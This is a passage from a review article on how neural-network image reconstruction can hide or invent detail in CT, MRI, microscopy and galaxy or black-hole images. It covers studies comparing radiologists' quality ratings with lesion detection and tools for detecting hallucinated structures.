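| 36% of standard | 15.4 | 8.8 | 201 (58%) | 205 (59%) |

The neural network did not significantly change detection at any dose, but lowering the dose reduced it substantially. The lowest-dose AI images had less noise than the standard-dose iterative images, yet the radiologists found 84 fewer lesions in them. Among lesions of 1 cm or less, detection fell from 79% to 45%.

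Averaging neighboring pixels makes an image smoother but can make small lesions harder to see. Suppose a lesion is 20 units darker than the surrounding liver, and noise shifts each pixel's value by about 10 units. Replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 block reduces the noise to about 3.3 units. A lesion that fills the block is still 20 units darker, so it stands out three times as clearly, but a lesion one pixel wide is now only 2.2 units darker and stands out a third as clearly.

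Neural networks smooth more selectively than this, but a small dark spot can still look like noise, especially at a low dose. The researchers measured noise in regions of about 1 square centimetre, larger than many of the lesions, so their noise figures would not show if a small one was lost. At the lowest dose, the radiologists found 16 of the 64 lesions of 5 mm or less with AI and 21 with the iterative method. That difference could easily be due to chance, and for lesions between 5 and 10 mm they did slightly better with the AI images.

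The study's comparison between doses has some weaknesses. The radiologist who established which lesions were real relied partly on the standard-dose scans, which may have favoured that dose. The low-dose scans were also taken slightly later, when the contrast agent brightened the liver a little less. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two methods at the same dose. The study shows that a less noisy image can be worse for finding lesions, but the researchers didn't collect quality ratings, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would have preferred the less noisy images.

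In *Is it possible to use low-dose deep learning reconstruction*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2022) scanned 154 patients twice, once at full dose and once at 70%, 50% or 30% of that dose, depending on the patient's group. Three radiologists rated the scans' overall quality from 1 to 5 and searched them for metastases.

The detection score combines the lesions found, the false alarms and the radiologists' confidence. It is roughly the probability that a reader is more suspicious of a real lesion than of anything in a scan without one. These are the results, with detection scores for lesions smaller than 1 cm:

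| Low dose | Rating: full-dose back projection | Rating: full-dose iterative | Rating: low-dose AI | Detection: full-dose back projection | Detection: full-dose iterative | Detection: low-dose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.72 | 4.15 | 4.16 | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.886 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 4.21 | 3.89 | 0.884 | 0.898 | 0.844 |
| 30% | 3.68 | 4.12 | 3.50 | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0.769 |

Lyu and colleagues tested for non-inferiority, which means they set a tolerable loss in advance and checked whether the results ruled out a larger one. They allowed a loss of 0.5 points in the rating and 0.10 in the detection score. Dose reductions of 30% and 50% passed on both measures. A 70% reduction failed on detecting small metastases but passed for those of 1 cm or more.

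The ratings were a less consistent warning about the 70% reduction. The AI images scored 0.18 points lower than full-dose back projection, which was within the tolerable loss. They scored 0.62 points lower than full-dose iterative reconstruction and failed that comparison. A hospital replacing back projection could therefore have approved the dose on ratings alone, while one replacing iterative reconstruction would have rejected it.

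Passing the test doesn't mean the images were equally useful. At half the dose, the radiologists rated the AI images higher than full-dose back projection, but their detection score for small lesions was 0.04 lower with the AI images. This difference could be due to chance, but it is a milder version of the pattern Jensen and colleagues found in 2022.

The 2025 study found a much larger loss at a similar dose, 7.8 milligrays compared with 6.8 in Lyu and colleagues' half-dose group. Its lesions were smaller, averaging 0.9 cm instead of about 1.6 cm, which may partly explain the difference. It also included 233 lesions of 1 cm or less, compared with 61 under 1 cm in the half-dose group, so it is the stronger evidence on small lesions. It gives reason to doubt that halving the dose is safe when small lesions matter. GE Healthcare, which sells the neural network used in both studies, had given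 one member of Lyu's team a research fellowship and employed another.

Lyu and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the software itself as the 2025 study. At every dose, the radiologists rated the AI images highest but didn't detect significantly more lesions in them, though when all the doses were combined, their sensitivity was somewhat higher with AI than with back projection. In a separate test with artificial lesions in a plastic test object, readers did equally well with AI and iterative images and about 3 percentage points worse with back projection.

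### Different images from the same scan

When two programs reconstruct the same raw data, both start with the same information about the patient. Liu, Zhang and Xiong's proof about ideal classifiers implies that processing could not help a perfect reader. But radiologists aren't perfect, and removing noise might help them notice something already in the data.

In one study, the scans radiologists preferred made no measurable difference to how well they found blood clots in the legs. *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) compared scans of 51 patients, 20 of whom had clots, reconstructed with a neural network, an iterative method and back projection. All three readers strongly preferred the neural network's images. The most experienced reader rated 36 of those 51 images above standard, compared with two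 of the iterative images and none of the back-projection images. Yet this reader identified 70% of the patients with clots using each method. The other two readers' results differed between methods by only one patient.

Asari and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect: the clots were already so easy to see that better images couldn't help much. That is plausible for clots longer than 5 cm, since the readers found nearly all of those with every method. It doesn't explain the results for shorter clots, because the three readers identified 54%, 38% and 31% of the patients who had them when using the AI images, which left plenty of room for improvement. However, the study had so few patients that it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

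*Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (Kanan, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compared an iterative method with low, medium and high settings of the same neural network in 121 patients. Two radiologists counted up to ten metastases per patient. Both rated image quality higher at each step from the iterative method to the high setting. The senior radiologist counted 686 metastases in total with the iterative method, 674 with the low and medium settings, and 733 with the high setting. The junior radiologist's count rose only from 673 to 686, which was not a significant change.

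A higher count could include false lesions, so Kanan and colleagues checked the 12 patients in whom both radiologists had found more metastases with the strongest AI setting. A third radiologist confirmed the difference in ten of them, and other scans showed that the 14 additional lesions, with a median size of 7 mm, were real. In two other patients, both radiologists had found fewer metastases with the strongest setting, and the third radiologist confirmed the difference in one. The strongest setting seems to have revealed some real metastases, but the ratings also rose at two weaker settings that gave no such benefit.

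In *Improving detection performance of hepatocellular carcinoma* (Okimoto, Yasaka and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists also detected liver cancer better with a neural network than with an iterative method. The study included 49 patients, 26 of whom had the cancer.

*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of ratings and performance improving together. It compared two neural networks from Canon, one that removes noise and one that also increases the resolution, on the same scans of 47 patients, 21 of whom had a total of 117 metastases. All three readers gave the higher-resolution images better overall ratings, and their average detection score rose from 0.797 to 0.842.

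The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. Across the three readers, false alarms fell from 332 to 244, while the number of metastases found rose only from 273 to 280, out of a possible 351. No individual reader's detection rate changed significantly, and the most experienced reader found three fewer metastases with his or her preferred images.

That result is reassuring about one risk of super-resolution. A network that adds fine detail could have created convincing false metastases, but the readers reported fewer of them. The evidence is modest, though, because the improvement barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.042) and the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. The study also can't show whether either network is better than conventional reconstruction.

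### When a program looks for the cancer

Large studies of radiologists are slow and expensive, so van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, used a detection program to read the scans instead. They took scans from 1,535 patients and discarded some of the k-space data to simulate scanning four and eight times faster. A neural network then repaired the images. For comparison, they also made a crude reconstruction by applying a Fourier transform to the remaining data.

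The detection program had learned to find likely cancers in full scans. Van Lohuizen and colleagues measured how many it found as they allowed it between 0.1 and 2.5 false alarms per patient, and combined the results into one score, where higher is better. These are the results for 306 patients whose scans neither program had seen in training:

| Images | SSIM | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1 (reference) | 1.58 |
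| Fourfold, crude | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Fourfold, neural network | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Eightfold, crude | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Eightfold, neural network | 0.67 | 1.12 |

At fourfold acceleration, the network raised SSIM substantially but didn't significantly improve the detection score, which stayed well below that for full scans. In a separate analysis by patient, the program identified 84% of the patients with likely cancer with either the full scans or the fourfold reconstructions. But it correctly cleared 75% of the other patients with the full scans and only 54% with the reconstructions, so almost half would have received a false alarm.

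At fourfold acceleration, the network recovered about 31% of the lost SSIM but only about 14% of the lost detection score. At eightfold, the figures were closer, at 33% and 27%, although the improvement in detection was again not statistically significant (*p* = 0.067). SSIM may therefore reflect some diagnostic benefit, but the researchers couldn't have used it to determine how much detection performance they had lost compared with a full scan.

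Van Lohuizen and colleagues describe the reconstructed images as visually appealing, but they measured visual quality with SSIM, the similarity score they had trained the network to maximise, and didn't ask radiologists to rate it. The results are therefore evidence against relying on a similarity score, but they don't show that human preferences are misleading.

It is also unclear how closely the program's judgments match a radiologist's. The researchers chose 30 cases, half where acceleration had changed the program's findings most and half where it had changed them least. An experienced radiologist compared the full and accelerated images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the radiologist and the program was 0.4 at eightfold acceleration and 0.2 at fourfold, a result compatible with chance.

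Some of the program's errors may have come from the images looking unfamiliar rather than from information missing in them, because the researchers didn't retrain it on reconstructed scans. They argue that radiologists don't retrain for each new method either, and that retraining could have taught the program to overlook hallucinations. But a radiologist may adapt to a change in texture that confuses a program. The researchers also worked from finished images because they didn't have the raw data from the scanner's separate coils, so a commercial system might perform better.

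### When a good rating misleads

With conventional reconstruction, poor data usually produce a visibly poor image, so a radiologist's rating also gives a rough idea of how much the scanner measured. A neural network can weaken this connection. In Delfino and colleagues' eightfold brain scan, the image still looked usable even though the simulated lesion was missing. They point out that the image would have passed a quality rating, but that asking radiologists to find the known lesion would have exposed the problem. They also warn that radiologists who don't know AI has enhanced an image may be less likely to allow for its limitations.

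Ratings can still help when radiologists compare images from the same program at different doses. In Lyu and colleagues' study, ratings of the AI images fell from 4.16 to 3.50 as the dose fell from 70% to 30%. Ratings are more likely to mislead when a new program is combined with a lower dose, as in the 2022 liver study, because the program can raise the rating by more than the lower dose reduces it.

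Lesion size also matters. In the 2025 liver study, detection of lesions larger than 1 cm fell from 90% with standard-dose iterative images to 87% with the lowest-dose AI images, which was not a significant change. A clinic that needs to find only large lesions might safely use low-dose images that its radiologists like. But a surgeon deciding whether to remove part of a liver also needs to know about small ones, and a rating of the whole image gives little information about them.

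Asking radiologists more specific questions may help. *Comparing synthetic mammograms based on wide-angle digital breast tomosynthesis with digital mammograms* uses ten quality criteria chosen for their relevance to the clinical task, to avoid a "beauty contest". But specific ratings can also mislead. The radiologists in Lyu and colleagues' study found lesions more conspicuous in the AI images and were more confident about them at every dose, although they didn't detect significantly more lesions at any one dose. Raters who can compare each image with a full scan, as the radiologists judging PaDIS-MRI could, have a better chance of noticing what is missing.

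The studies that processed the same scan in different ways are the most relevant to preference tuning, which also compares several outputs from one measurement. In those studies, choosing the preferred images would have done little harm and might sometimes have helped. However, none of the researchers had trained the programs to earn high ratings. A rating that is harmless for choosing between two finished products could become unreliable once a program learns to maximise it, as happened with CLIP-IQA for photographs. Researchers could test this by tuning a reconstruction program on radiologists' ratings and measuring detection of small lesions before and after, at the same dose.

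## Whether the conflict arises in microscopy and astronomy

When doctors doubt a finding on a scan, they can often compare it with another scan, a biopsy or the patient's later health. Biologists and astronomers may have no such check, because an image can be the only evidence that a structure exists. Neural networks have produced false detail in microscope and telescope images, as they have in medical scans. No published study appears to have used people's preferences to tune a program that restores microscope or telescope images, so it is unknown whether tuning for appeal would make the problem worse. The concern that it would rests on analogy with photographs.

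### How a network sharpens a microscope image

An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, because light spreads out as it passes through the lens. *Advancing biological super-resolution microscopy through deep learning* explains that "super-resolution" in microscopy means getting past this limit, whereas for everyday photographs people often judge it by eye. Looking sharp is therefore not enough for a microscope image.

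Special microscopes can get past the resolution limit, but they are expensive and often slow. The alternative is to record the same cells at low and high resolution and train a network to turn the first image into the second. *Deep learning in light–matter interactions* describes a generative adversarial network trained this way on cells and nanoparticles. The network did better than standard deconvolution, which calculates a sharper image from the known blur of the lens, and it matched the resolution of the method that produced the high-resolution training images.

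The danger arises when samples differ from the training data. Suppose a blurred band can be either two thin fibres side by side or one thick fibre, and 95% of such bands in the training cells are pairs. A network that draws the likelier answer will always draw a pair. It will be right 95% of the time on new cells of the same type, so it will do very well on an ordinary test. But if a biologist then studies a mutant cell in which only 20% of the bands are pairs, the network will be wrong 80% of the time, and its images will hide the mutation's effect.

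In *Image Restoration*, Li and colleagues describe older methods as "content unaware" because they use no information about the shapes a sample usually contains. This makes them less powerful than neural networks but more dependable on new samples. A network that learns deconvolution purely from examples depends heavily on its training pairs and may produce artefacts on other samples. The sharp images in those pairs can be the output of older restoration software, so the network may also learn that software's mistakes. Building the microscope's known blur into the network may make it more reliable and reduce the number of real examples it needs.

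Biologists use the brightness of a fluorescent label to estimate how much of a protein a cell contains. An image with every structure in the right place could still lead to a wrong estimate if its brightness is wrong.

### The dispute over confocal and STED images

One of the best-known early results came in December 2018, when Aydogan Ozcan's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) presented a network that converted images from a confocal microscope, a common laboratory instrument, into images resembling those from stimulated emission depletion (STED). A STED microscope shows much finer detail by using a second laser to switch off the dye around each point it scans. Akst's *AI Networks Generate Super-Resolution from Basic Microscopy* reported Ozcan's hope that far more laboratories could now have such images, as well as sceptics' doubts that the network could enhance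 types of sample it had never seen.

Ozcan later described the work in *Light People* as "beating the diffraction limit of light". That fairly describes how fine the detail in the output was for familiar samples, such as the nuclei of HeLa cells, a widely used line of human cancer cells. The confocal image did not contain all of this detail, because a lens passes no pattern finer than a fixed cutoff. The network had to infer anything finer from its training pairs. Ozcan's claim is compatible with the sceptics' doubts, because good results on one type of cell are weak evidence of how well the network will do on another.

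### Blurring the output again

*No-Reference Hallucination Assessment for AI-Reconstructed Fluorescence Microscopy Image* introduces HallAssess, a method that checks for hallucinations without a sharp reference image. It applies a model of the microscope's blur and noise to the network's output, then compares the result with the image the microscope recorded. Any structure that the network invented or removed should show up as a mismatch between the two. In its developers' tests on several network types, covering both noise removal and super-resolution, HallAssess detected hallucinations.

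This is a data-consistency check, so it would miss the false pair of fibres in the earlier example, which produces the same blurred band as one thick fibre. It also needs an accurate model of the microscope. It is mainly useful for catching networks whose outputs depart from their input.

### AQuA and virtual staining

A virtual-staining network can turn an image of autofluorescence, the faint natural glow of unstained tissue, into one that looks stained. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* presents AQuA, a program from Ozcan's laboratory that checks whether a virtually stained image is good enough to use.

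AQuA uses one network to convert the stained-looking image back into an autofluorescence image and another to stain that image again. Repeating this produces a series of five stained images in which small errors accumulate and become easier to detect. Four or five classifiers then score the series, and AQuA accepts or rejects the original image by comparing their combined score with a threshold.

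AQuA's decisions were 99.8% accurate on about 2,100 images of kidney tissue and 97.8% accurate on about 2,400 images of lung tissue. Three common scores, including PSNR, that compare an image with the real stain could not separate good images from bad.

The developers also asked three pathologists to rate images without seeing the real stain, and analysed those on which the three agreed:

| Tissue | Images from well-trained networks | Accepted by AQuA | Accepted by pathologists | Images from poorly trained networks | Rejected by AQuA |
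|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 66 | 100% | 98.5% | 61 | 100% |
| Lung | 59 | 100% | 98.3% | 40 | 100% |

The pathologists approved some of the images from poorly trained networks. In two kidney examples, several nuclei were missing, but the rest of the tissue looked properly stained. In a lung transplant case, the real stain showed a dense cluster of immune cells, which suggested that the patient's body was rejecting the organ. One poorly trained network's image looked well stained but left out many of these cells, so a pathologist could have concluded that there was no rejection.

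The developers describe AQuA's performance as "superhuman", but their method of labelling images weakens that claim. They labelled an image bad if it came from a network whose training was stopped early, and good if it came from one trained for longer. They did not count the false and missing cells in each image. AQuA's accuracy therefore measures how well it recognises the output of an undertrained network. A pathologist who approved an image from such a network may have missed a hallucination, or the image may have had no important errors.

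Another test suggests that AQuA can detect more than one kind of failure. The developers trained another staining network on only 66 pairs of images, which made it fail in a different way, and AQuA still identified its output correctly. However, the main tests of virtual staining used tissue from only three kidney patients and one lung patient.

AQuA has trouble with unfamiliar samples too. It accepted one lung image, made up almost entirely of red blood cells, that the pathologists rejected. The developers attribute this to the small number of red blood cells in the training data. AQuA could also miss a false nucleus if nothing in the image shows that it is false, as could a pathologist without the real stain for comparison.

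UCLA's *Autonomous detection of AI hallucinations in digital pathology* quotes Ozcan calling AQuA "a digital second opinion" that checks that each slide is safe for diagnosis. The tests support a narrower use, detecting when a staining network has started to fail. *Optical digital twins for disease prevention, diagnosis, therapy, and intervention* recommends also checking each virtual stain against the raw optical data, which would tie the image more closely to the patient's tissue.

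### What experts see in sharper images

Work with atomic force microscopes offers a rare comparison between experts' ratings and measured error. These microscopes map the height of a surface by moving a fine tip across it, which can take several minutes. Researchers scanned a plastic membrane and a rough titanium film at 128 by 128 pixels and again at 512 by 512. They enlarged the coarse scans with three conventional methods and with seven neural networks trained on everyday photographs.

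The networks' images were no closer to the detailed scans than those from conventional methods. On the titanium film, PSNR was 33.11 decibels for bicubic enlargement and 32.59 for the network RCAN, not a significant difference. The networks did much better on no-reference scores such as NIQE, where lower is better, which fell from 9.53 to 7.59.

Three specialists in this kind of microscopy then rated images from two of the networks and from the conventional methods, without knowing which was which. They could see the detailed scan and scored quality and fidelity separately. The networks' images scored significantly higher on both.

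The fidelity ratings have two plausible explanations. The experts may have noticed correct edges that PSNR undervalues. Some of the detailed scans also contained streaks from the scanning process, and PSNR would penalise a network for leaving these out. Alternatively, sharpness itself may have made the images seem more accurate, even with the reference in view. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for preference tuning. A few small features in the networks' images did not appear in the detailed scan. The researchers suggest rescanning a sample of these places at higher resolution.

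Programs that generate scientific images from scratch can also produce images that look realistic but are inaccurate. *Synthetic Scientific Image Generation with VAE, GAN, and Diffusion Model Architectures* (Sordo, Chagnon and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of generator on images of rock sediment, composite fibres and plant roots. According to Berkeley Lab, where most of the team works, StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, produced coherent images consistent with physical and biological properties. Diffusion models such as DALL-E 2 produced highly realistic images that were sometimes scientifically inaccurate.

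Daniela Ushizima, who led the project, says that automatic scores can miss subtle scientific errors and that experts must still check the images. That check can be hard. Peter Andeer, a biologist on the team, reports that he and several others failed to pick out the real images of plant roots from sets that included generated ones.

Andeer takes this as a sign of accuracy, but a line-up tests whether images look real. If a generator made every root 10% too thick, each image might look normal to a specialist, and a model trained on those images could learn the wrong thickness. Measuring the roots in a few hundred real and generated images would reveal the error. Experts are probably more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging images one at a time.

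### Sharpened galaxies

Earth's atmosphere blurs images of galaxies, much as a lens blurs images of cells. Schawinski et al. (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Networks recover features in astrophysical images of galaxies*, blurred existing galaxy images, added noise, and trained a network to restore the originals. The network recovered dust lanes, regions of star formation and the shapes of spiral arms that ordinary deconvolution could not. They attribute this to its training on galaxies with similar properties. That training could also lead the network to give an unusual galaxy ordinary features.

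*The DAWES review 10* (2022), a survey of deep learning for galaxy images, warns that neural networks can add artefacts that make sense statistically but not in an individual image. This may matter less in astronomy than in medicine, since astronomers often study thousands of galaxies together. If a network draws spiral arms on the wrong galaxies, a count of spiral galaxies will still be correct as long as the overall share with spiral arms is right.

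But when the images don't show a feature, the share of samples that have it comes from the training set. Suppose a survey's images are too blurred to show spiral arms, and 60% of the training galaxies have them. A network that draws posterior samples will give arms to about 60% of the survey's galaxies, even if the true figure is 30%. This is especially risky for very distant galaxies, which appear as they were billions of years ago, because astronomers often study them to learn how galaxies have changed.

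A diffusion model can at least show where it is guessing. *Diffusion Models for Probabilistic Deconvolution of Galaxy Images* (2023) proposes one for this reason, noting that traditional deconvolution returns a single image and that earlier generators often produced too little variety. *Bayesian Deconvolution of Astronomical Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) goes further and measures how much of an image comes from the prior. Its model learned from simulated galaxies, then sharpened real images from the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii. For each galaxy it drew 256 samples and calculated, at every pixel,

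variance ratio = variance among samples for this galaxy / variance among galaxies in general

If a pixel's brightness has a variance of 4 among galaxies in general and 0.04 among the samples, the ratio is 0.01, and the observation has largely determined that pixel's brightness. A ratio near 1 means that the observation has added almost no information about it. In tests on simulated galaxies, the average ratio near the centre rose from 0.011 for the brightest galaxies to 0.069 for the faintest, as expected when noise hides more of the signal.

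The researchers compared the real galaxies by eye with images from the Hubble Space Telescope, which orbits above the atmosphere. For two fairly near galaxies, the centre had a low variance ratio and the outskirts depended more on the prior. For a much more distant galaxy, a single sample showed many surrounding features that were invisible in Hubble's image. Distant galaxies look smaller, so the model had to enlarge this one as well as sharpen it. The model had also learned from simulated galaxies that were much nearer in distance and time. The mean of the 256 samples contained fewer false features than the single sample, as the theory of the posterior mean suggests.

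Two of the researchers' conclusions go too far. They blurred one output again, found that it closely matched the observation, and called this "empirical proof" that the model had not hallucinated. But blurring removes any details in the null space, so the match can't rule out hallucinations there. They also treat a low variance ratio as a sign that the model isn't hallucinating, but samples from one model can agree on the same mistake. The method would also be difficult to use on every galaxy in a large survey, because at about 100 seconds per sample, 256 samples take roughly seven hours on one graphics processor.

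*Ground-based image deconvolution with Swin Transformer UNet* (2024) counted invented objects directly, which few medical studies have done. The researchers ran a detection program on sharpened images of 2,232 galaxies and on Hubble's images of the same galaxies, and counted a detection as false if its centre was more than five pixels from any detection in the Hubble image. They also measured errors in the brightness of small structures, which matter because astronomers infer physical properties from brightness. Their networks were not diffusion models, but the same tests would work on any program that sharpens galaxy images.

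### What CHEM found

Counting detections misses errors in shape and texture. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) developed a score for these errors, the Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric. They treat a hallucination as an image feature too large for noise to explain.

The method first splits the network's output and the true image into wavelets, small patterns of different sizes, directions and positions. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. Using galaxies with known true images, the developers then calculate an interval around each predicted coefficient that should contain the true one at least 99% of the time. The score for a coefficient is the average of

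min(max(|*p* − *t*| − *R*, 0), 1)

Here *p* is the predicted strength, *t* is the true strength and *R* is the distance from the prediction to either end of the interval. If the network predicts 0.9, the truth is 0.2 and *R* is 0.5, the error is 0.7 and the score is 0.2. If *R* were 0.8, the score would be zero. CHEM is the average score over all the coefficients. The cap of 1 keeps a single huge error from dominating the average.

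The researchers tested three networks on galaxy images from a large Hubble survey, with added blur and noise. A U-Net trained on squared error invented plausible texture that was absent from the true images. The other two, SUNet and Learnlets, showed no obvious hallucinations. Learnlets had only about 22,000 parameters, compared with the U-Net's 7.8 million. Its squared error was about the same as the U-Net's but its CHEM score was much better, so squared error alone would not have shown which of the two was safer.

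The U-Net was trained only to match the true image, so neither a judge of realism nor human preference can explain its false texture. The result also shows a limit of the theory behind the perception-distortion tradeoff, because a real network doesn't reach the lowest possible squared error and its mistakes can look like detail instead of blur.

As training continued, the U-Net's training loss kept falling while its hallucination score rose. SUNet showed the same pattern after about 200 passes through the data. The researchers interpret this as a tradeoff between accuracy and hallucination. Overfitting could explain at least part of this pattern, since a network that starts to memorise its training galaxies will have a lower training loss but make more mistakes on new galaxies.

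CHEM is good at narrowing down where hallucinations may be. On one galaxy image, its map of suspected hallucinations was concentrated in about 2% of the area, while warnings from the pixel intervals developed by Angelopoulos and colleagues covered 98%.

The score can miss frequent errors because the intervals are set using each network's own errors. Suppose the intervals start out equally wide for every image, and a network adds the same false feature to 2% of the galaxies used to set them. An interval that may miss only 1% of cases has to widen until it covers that feature, so the score will be zero. If the feature appeared in only 0.5% of galaxies, the interval could stay narrow and the error would raise the score. A network may therefore have a low CHEM score because it rarely hallucinates or because it does so regularly. Computing the score also requires the true image, so astronomers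 can use it to help choose a network but not to check an image of a newly discovered galaxy.

### Guarding against an expected ring

Researchers using the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, faced an extreme version of the problem. In 2019 they released the first image of a black hole's shadow, a dark centre inside a bright ring, in the galaxy M87. Theorists had already predicted such a ring. As in MRI, the instrument records spatial frequencies, and eight telescopes could sample only a small fraction of them. Many different images would have fitted the data, so the researchers worried that they would produce the one they expected.

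*Coloring Black Holes* (Ochigame, Skulberg and van Dongen, 2026) describes "imaging challenges" in which researchers practised on synthetic data, reconstructing a picture without knowing what it showed. Some of the pictures were simulated black holes, and one was a snowman, which a program or person biased towards rings would have had trouble producing.

For the real data, the collaboration set up four teams. According to *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), the teams could not discuss their images or which data looked unreliable. Two mainly used CLEAN, the traditional method in radio astronomy. The other two searched for an image that fitted the data and satisfied a hand-written prior. All four found a ring that was brighter on one side.

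The collaboration then tested its methods on simple shapes, including rings, crescents, filled disks and pairs of bright points. It simulated the data that the telescopes would have recorded for each shape, reconstructed an image from those data, and compared the result with the original. For one of three programs, it tried 37,500 combinations of settings and kept 1,572 that performed well. The ring in M87 remained stable across those settings. The published image is the average of the best result from each program.

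Critics argue in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022) that the ring is an artefact. The telescopes recorded almost no information at a scale of about 40 microarcseconds, roughly the expected size of the shadow, and the critics say this gap tends to create false structures of that size. They also question how independent the teams were, because every team knew what it was looking for, and say a blind test should use people who don't.

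Ochigame and colleagues agree that the teams were not blind in the strict sense used in particle physics, where researchers fix their analysis before they see the result. Each team could change its settings as often as it liked and could check on a website how similar its images were to the others'. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) notes that an experienced astronomer could already see signs of a ring in the calibrated data. These signs made real blindness difficult, but they also suggest that the ring did not come only from the imaging programs.

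The tests on simple shapes are a better answer to the critics than the separation of the teams. Four teams with the same expectation and the same gap in their data could all make the same mistake. But if the gap turned everything into a ring, the disks and pairs of points should have become rings too, and the collaboration chose settings that avoided this. The tests can't rule out every other shape, because researchers can only test the ones they think of.

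The collaboration has kept using these safeguards. For the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) describes five separate teams, although this time they already knew about some problems in the data. *Horizon-scale variability of M87\* from 2017–2021 EHT observations* (2025) reports that its teams worked on synthetic data without knowing the true images. After the true images were revealed, a problem emerged with one of the seven methods, and the researchers stopped counting that method's results as blind.

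### Where people's tastes come in

In 2023, four members of the collaboration used a machine-learning method called PRIMO to produce a thinner, sharper ring from the original M87 data. PRIMO filled gaps in the data with patterns it had learned from black hole simulations. Ochigame and colleagues point out that this risks circular reasoning, because a mistake in the simulations would carry over into the image. The original programs were less exposed to this risk because they used simulations as test cases alongside the simple shapes. PRIMO's developers reply that methods with no black hole model had already found the ring, which justified using one to refine it. That is a reasonable defence of the ring, but it doesn't independently confirm the added sharpness. The press release described a "sharper look", and most news reports repeated this without discussing the simulations.

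Taste affected the presentation of the 2019 image more openly. The collaboration chose glowing orange on black from well over 200 colour schemes, partly because people associate those colours with heat. It also changed the square image to the wide format common in photography. These choices made the picture more appealing without changing the measured brightness. Astronomers can keep such choices separate from the data, whereas preference tuning would build them into the program that reconstructs the image.

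Human judgement can also influence which network a laboratory uses. AQuA's developers chose their best virtual-staining networks partly by inspecting the results under pathologists' supervision and comparing them with the real stain. Without such a reference, a biologist who always picked the most typical-looking output would discard rare structures, just as the judge who liked clean scans discarded lesions.

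### The checks available in each field

Microscopists often have the best way to check a generated image, because they can image the same sample again. They can examine a cell with a STED microscope, scan part of a surface more finely, or stain a tissue slice with real dyes after recording its autofluorescence. These checks take time, which the network was meant to save, so laboratories will usually check only a small share of samples. The most useful samples to check are those that differ from the training data. Living cells are harder to check because they move between images.

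Astronomers can't prepare a second sample, but they can sometimes check a network's output with a second instrument. Hubble has taken sharper images of many galaxies that ground-based telescopes have also photographed, so researchers can use them to count the false features a network adds. But Hubble has covered only a small part of the sky, and a network that performs well there could still fail on rarer objects elsewhere.

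Simulated skies fill some of the gap by providing a known true image for every test, and they can include shapes that no theory predicts, such as the snowman. They are least informative about objects that nobody has imagined. No other instrument had produced a trusted image of M87's black hole at the same resolution, so confidence in the image rested mainly on simulations and agreement between methods. Ochigame and colleagues therefore consider the limited variation among the reconstructions more valuable evidence than the single famous picture. The telescopes have begun to detect sources at a wavelength of 0.87 millimetres instead of 1.3. Observations at the shorter wavelength could add an independent test, because they should reveal finer detail and show whether the sharper ring was right.

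## Whether validation catches false detail

The usual tests of programs that produce medical images would often miss a small false structure, because they measure average error or general appearance. Newer tools test for false detail directly. Nearly all need a true image or a planted signal, so they can help developers choose between programs but can't check a new patient's scan.

### What each kind of assessment costs and misses

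Delfino and colleagues describe three ways to judge image quality: task-based assessment, subjective rating and computed scores.

Task-based assessment is the only one of these methods that directly measures whether doctors can answer their clinical question from an image, and it takes the most work. Investigators must first establish which patients have the disease, for example from another kind of scan or an expert panel, and then have several readers examine the images. The result is specific to the scan settings, software version and patient information used in the test. Readers looking for metastases may also overlook a false structure elsewhere in the image.

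Subjective ratings are easier to collect because they need no defined task or reference standard, but readers interpret the points on a scale differently. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a systematic review, describes a study in which radiologists agreed 70% of the time when ranking images but only 25% of the time when scoring them on a scale. Part of that gap is expected because two people guessing agree more often when they have fewer options. A high rating also doesn't show that any particular lesion is visible.

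Computed scores cost almost nothing once a true image exists, but they average over the whole picture. The reviewers worked out how much PSNR changes when a program erases a lesion:

change in PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 + *f*(*r* − 1))

Here *f* is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and *r* is the squared error inside the lesion divided by the squared error elsewhere. A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres is about 6 mm across and fills 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. If erasing it makes the squared error there 100 times as large as elsewhere, PSNR changes by 0.03 decibels. A score with two decimal places would show this change, so the reviewers slightly overstate the problem when they describe it as below the precision at which developers usually report PSNR, but nobody could tell such a change from a trivial one.

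They suggest that developers who claim to preserve small lesions publish this figure beside their PSNR. Calculating it would take one line of arithmetic. It would show what PSNR can't detect, but not whether the lesions were preserved.

### What 263 studies of brain MRI measured

The reviewers searched seven databases in July 2026 and included 263 studies of accelerated or enhanced brain MRI. In 57 of them (21.7%), human readers assessed the images in some way. Only 18 (6.8%) recorded both a reader assessment and a pixel-based score for the same data, the minimum needed to test whether the score predicts readers' assessments. None reported a rank correlation, which would show whether images with higher scores also rank higher with readers.

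These counts are lower bounds, and the figure of 18 is probably much too low. The reviewers took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and index terms. They recorded a pixel-based score in only 84 of the 263 studies, which they call implausibly low for actual practice. They read the full papers to confirm that the 57 studies had used readers, but didn't check the score labels this way. They could also have missed a correlation reported only in the body of a paper.

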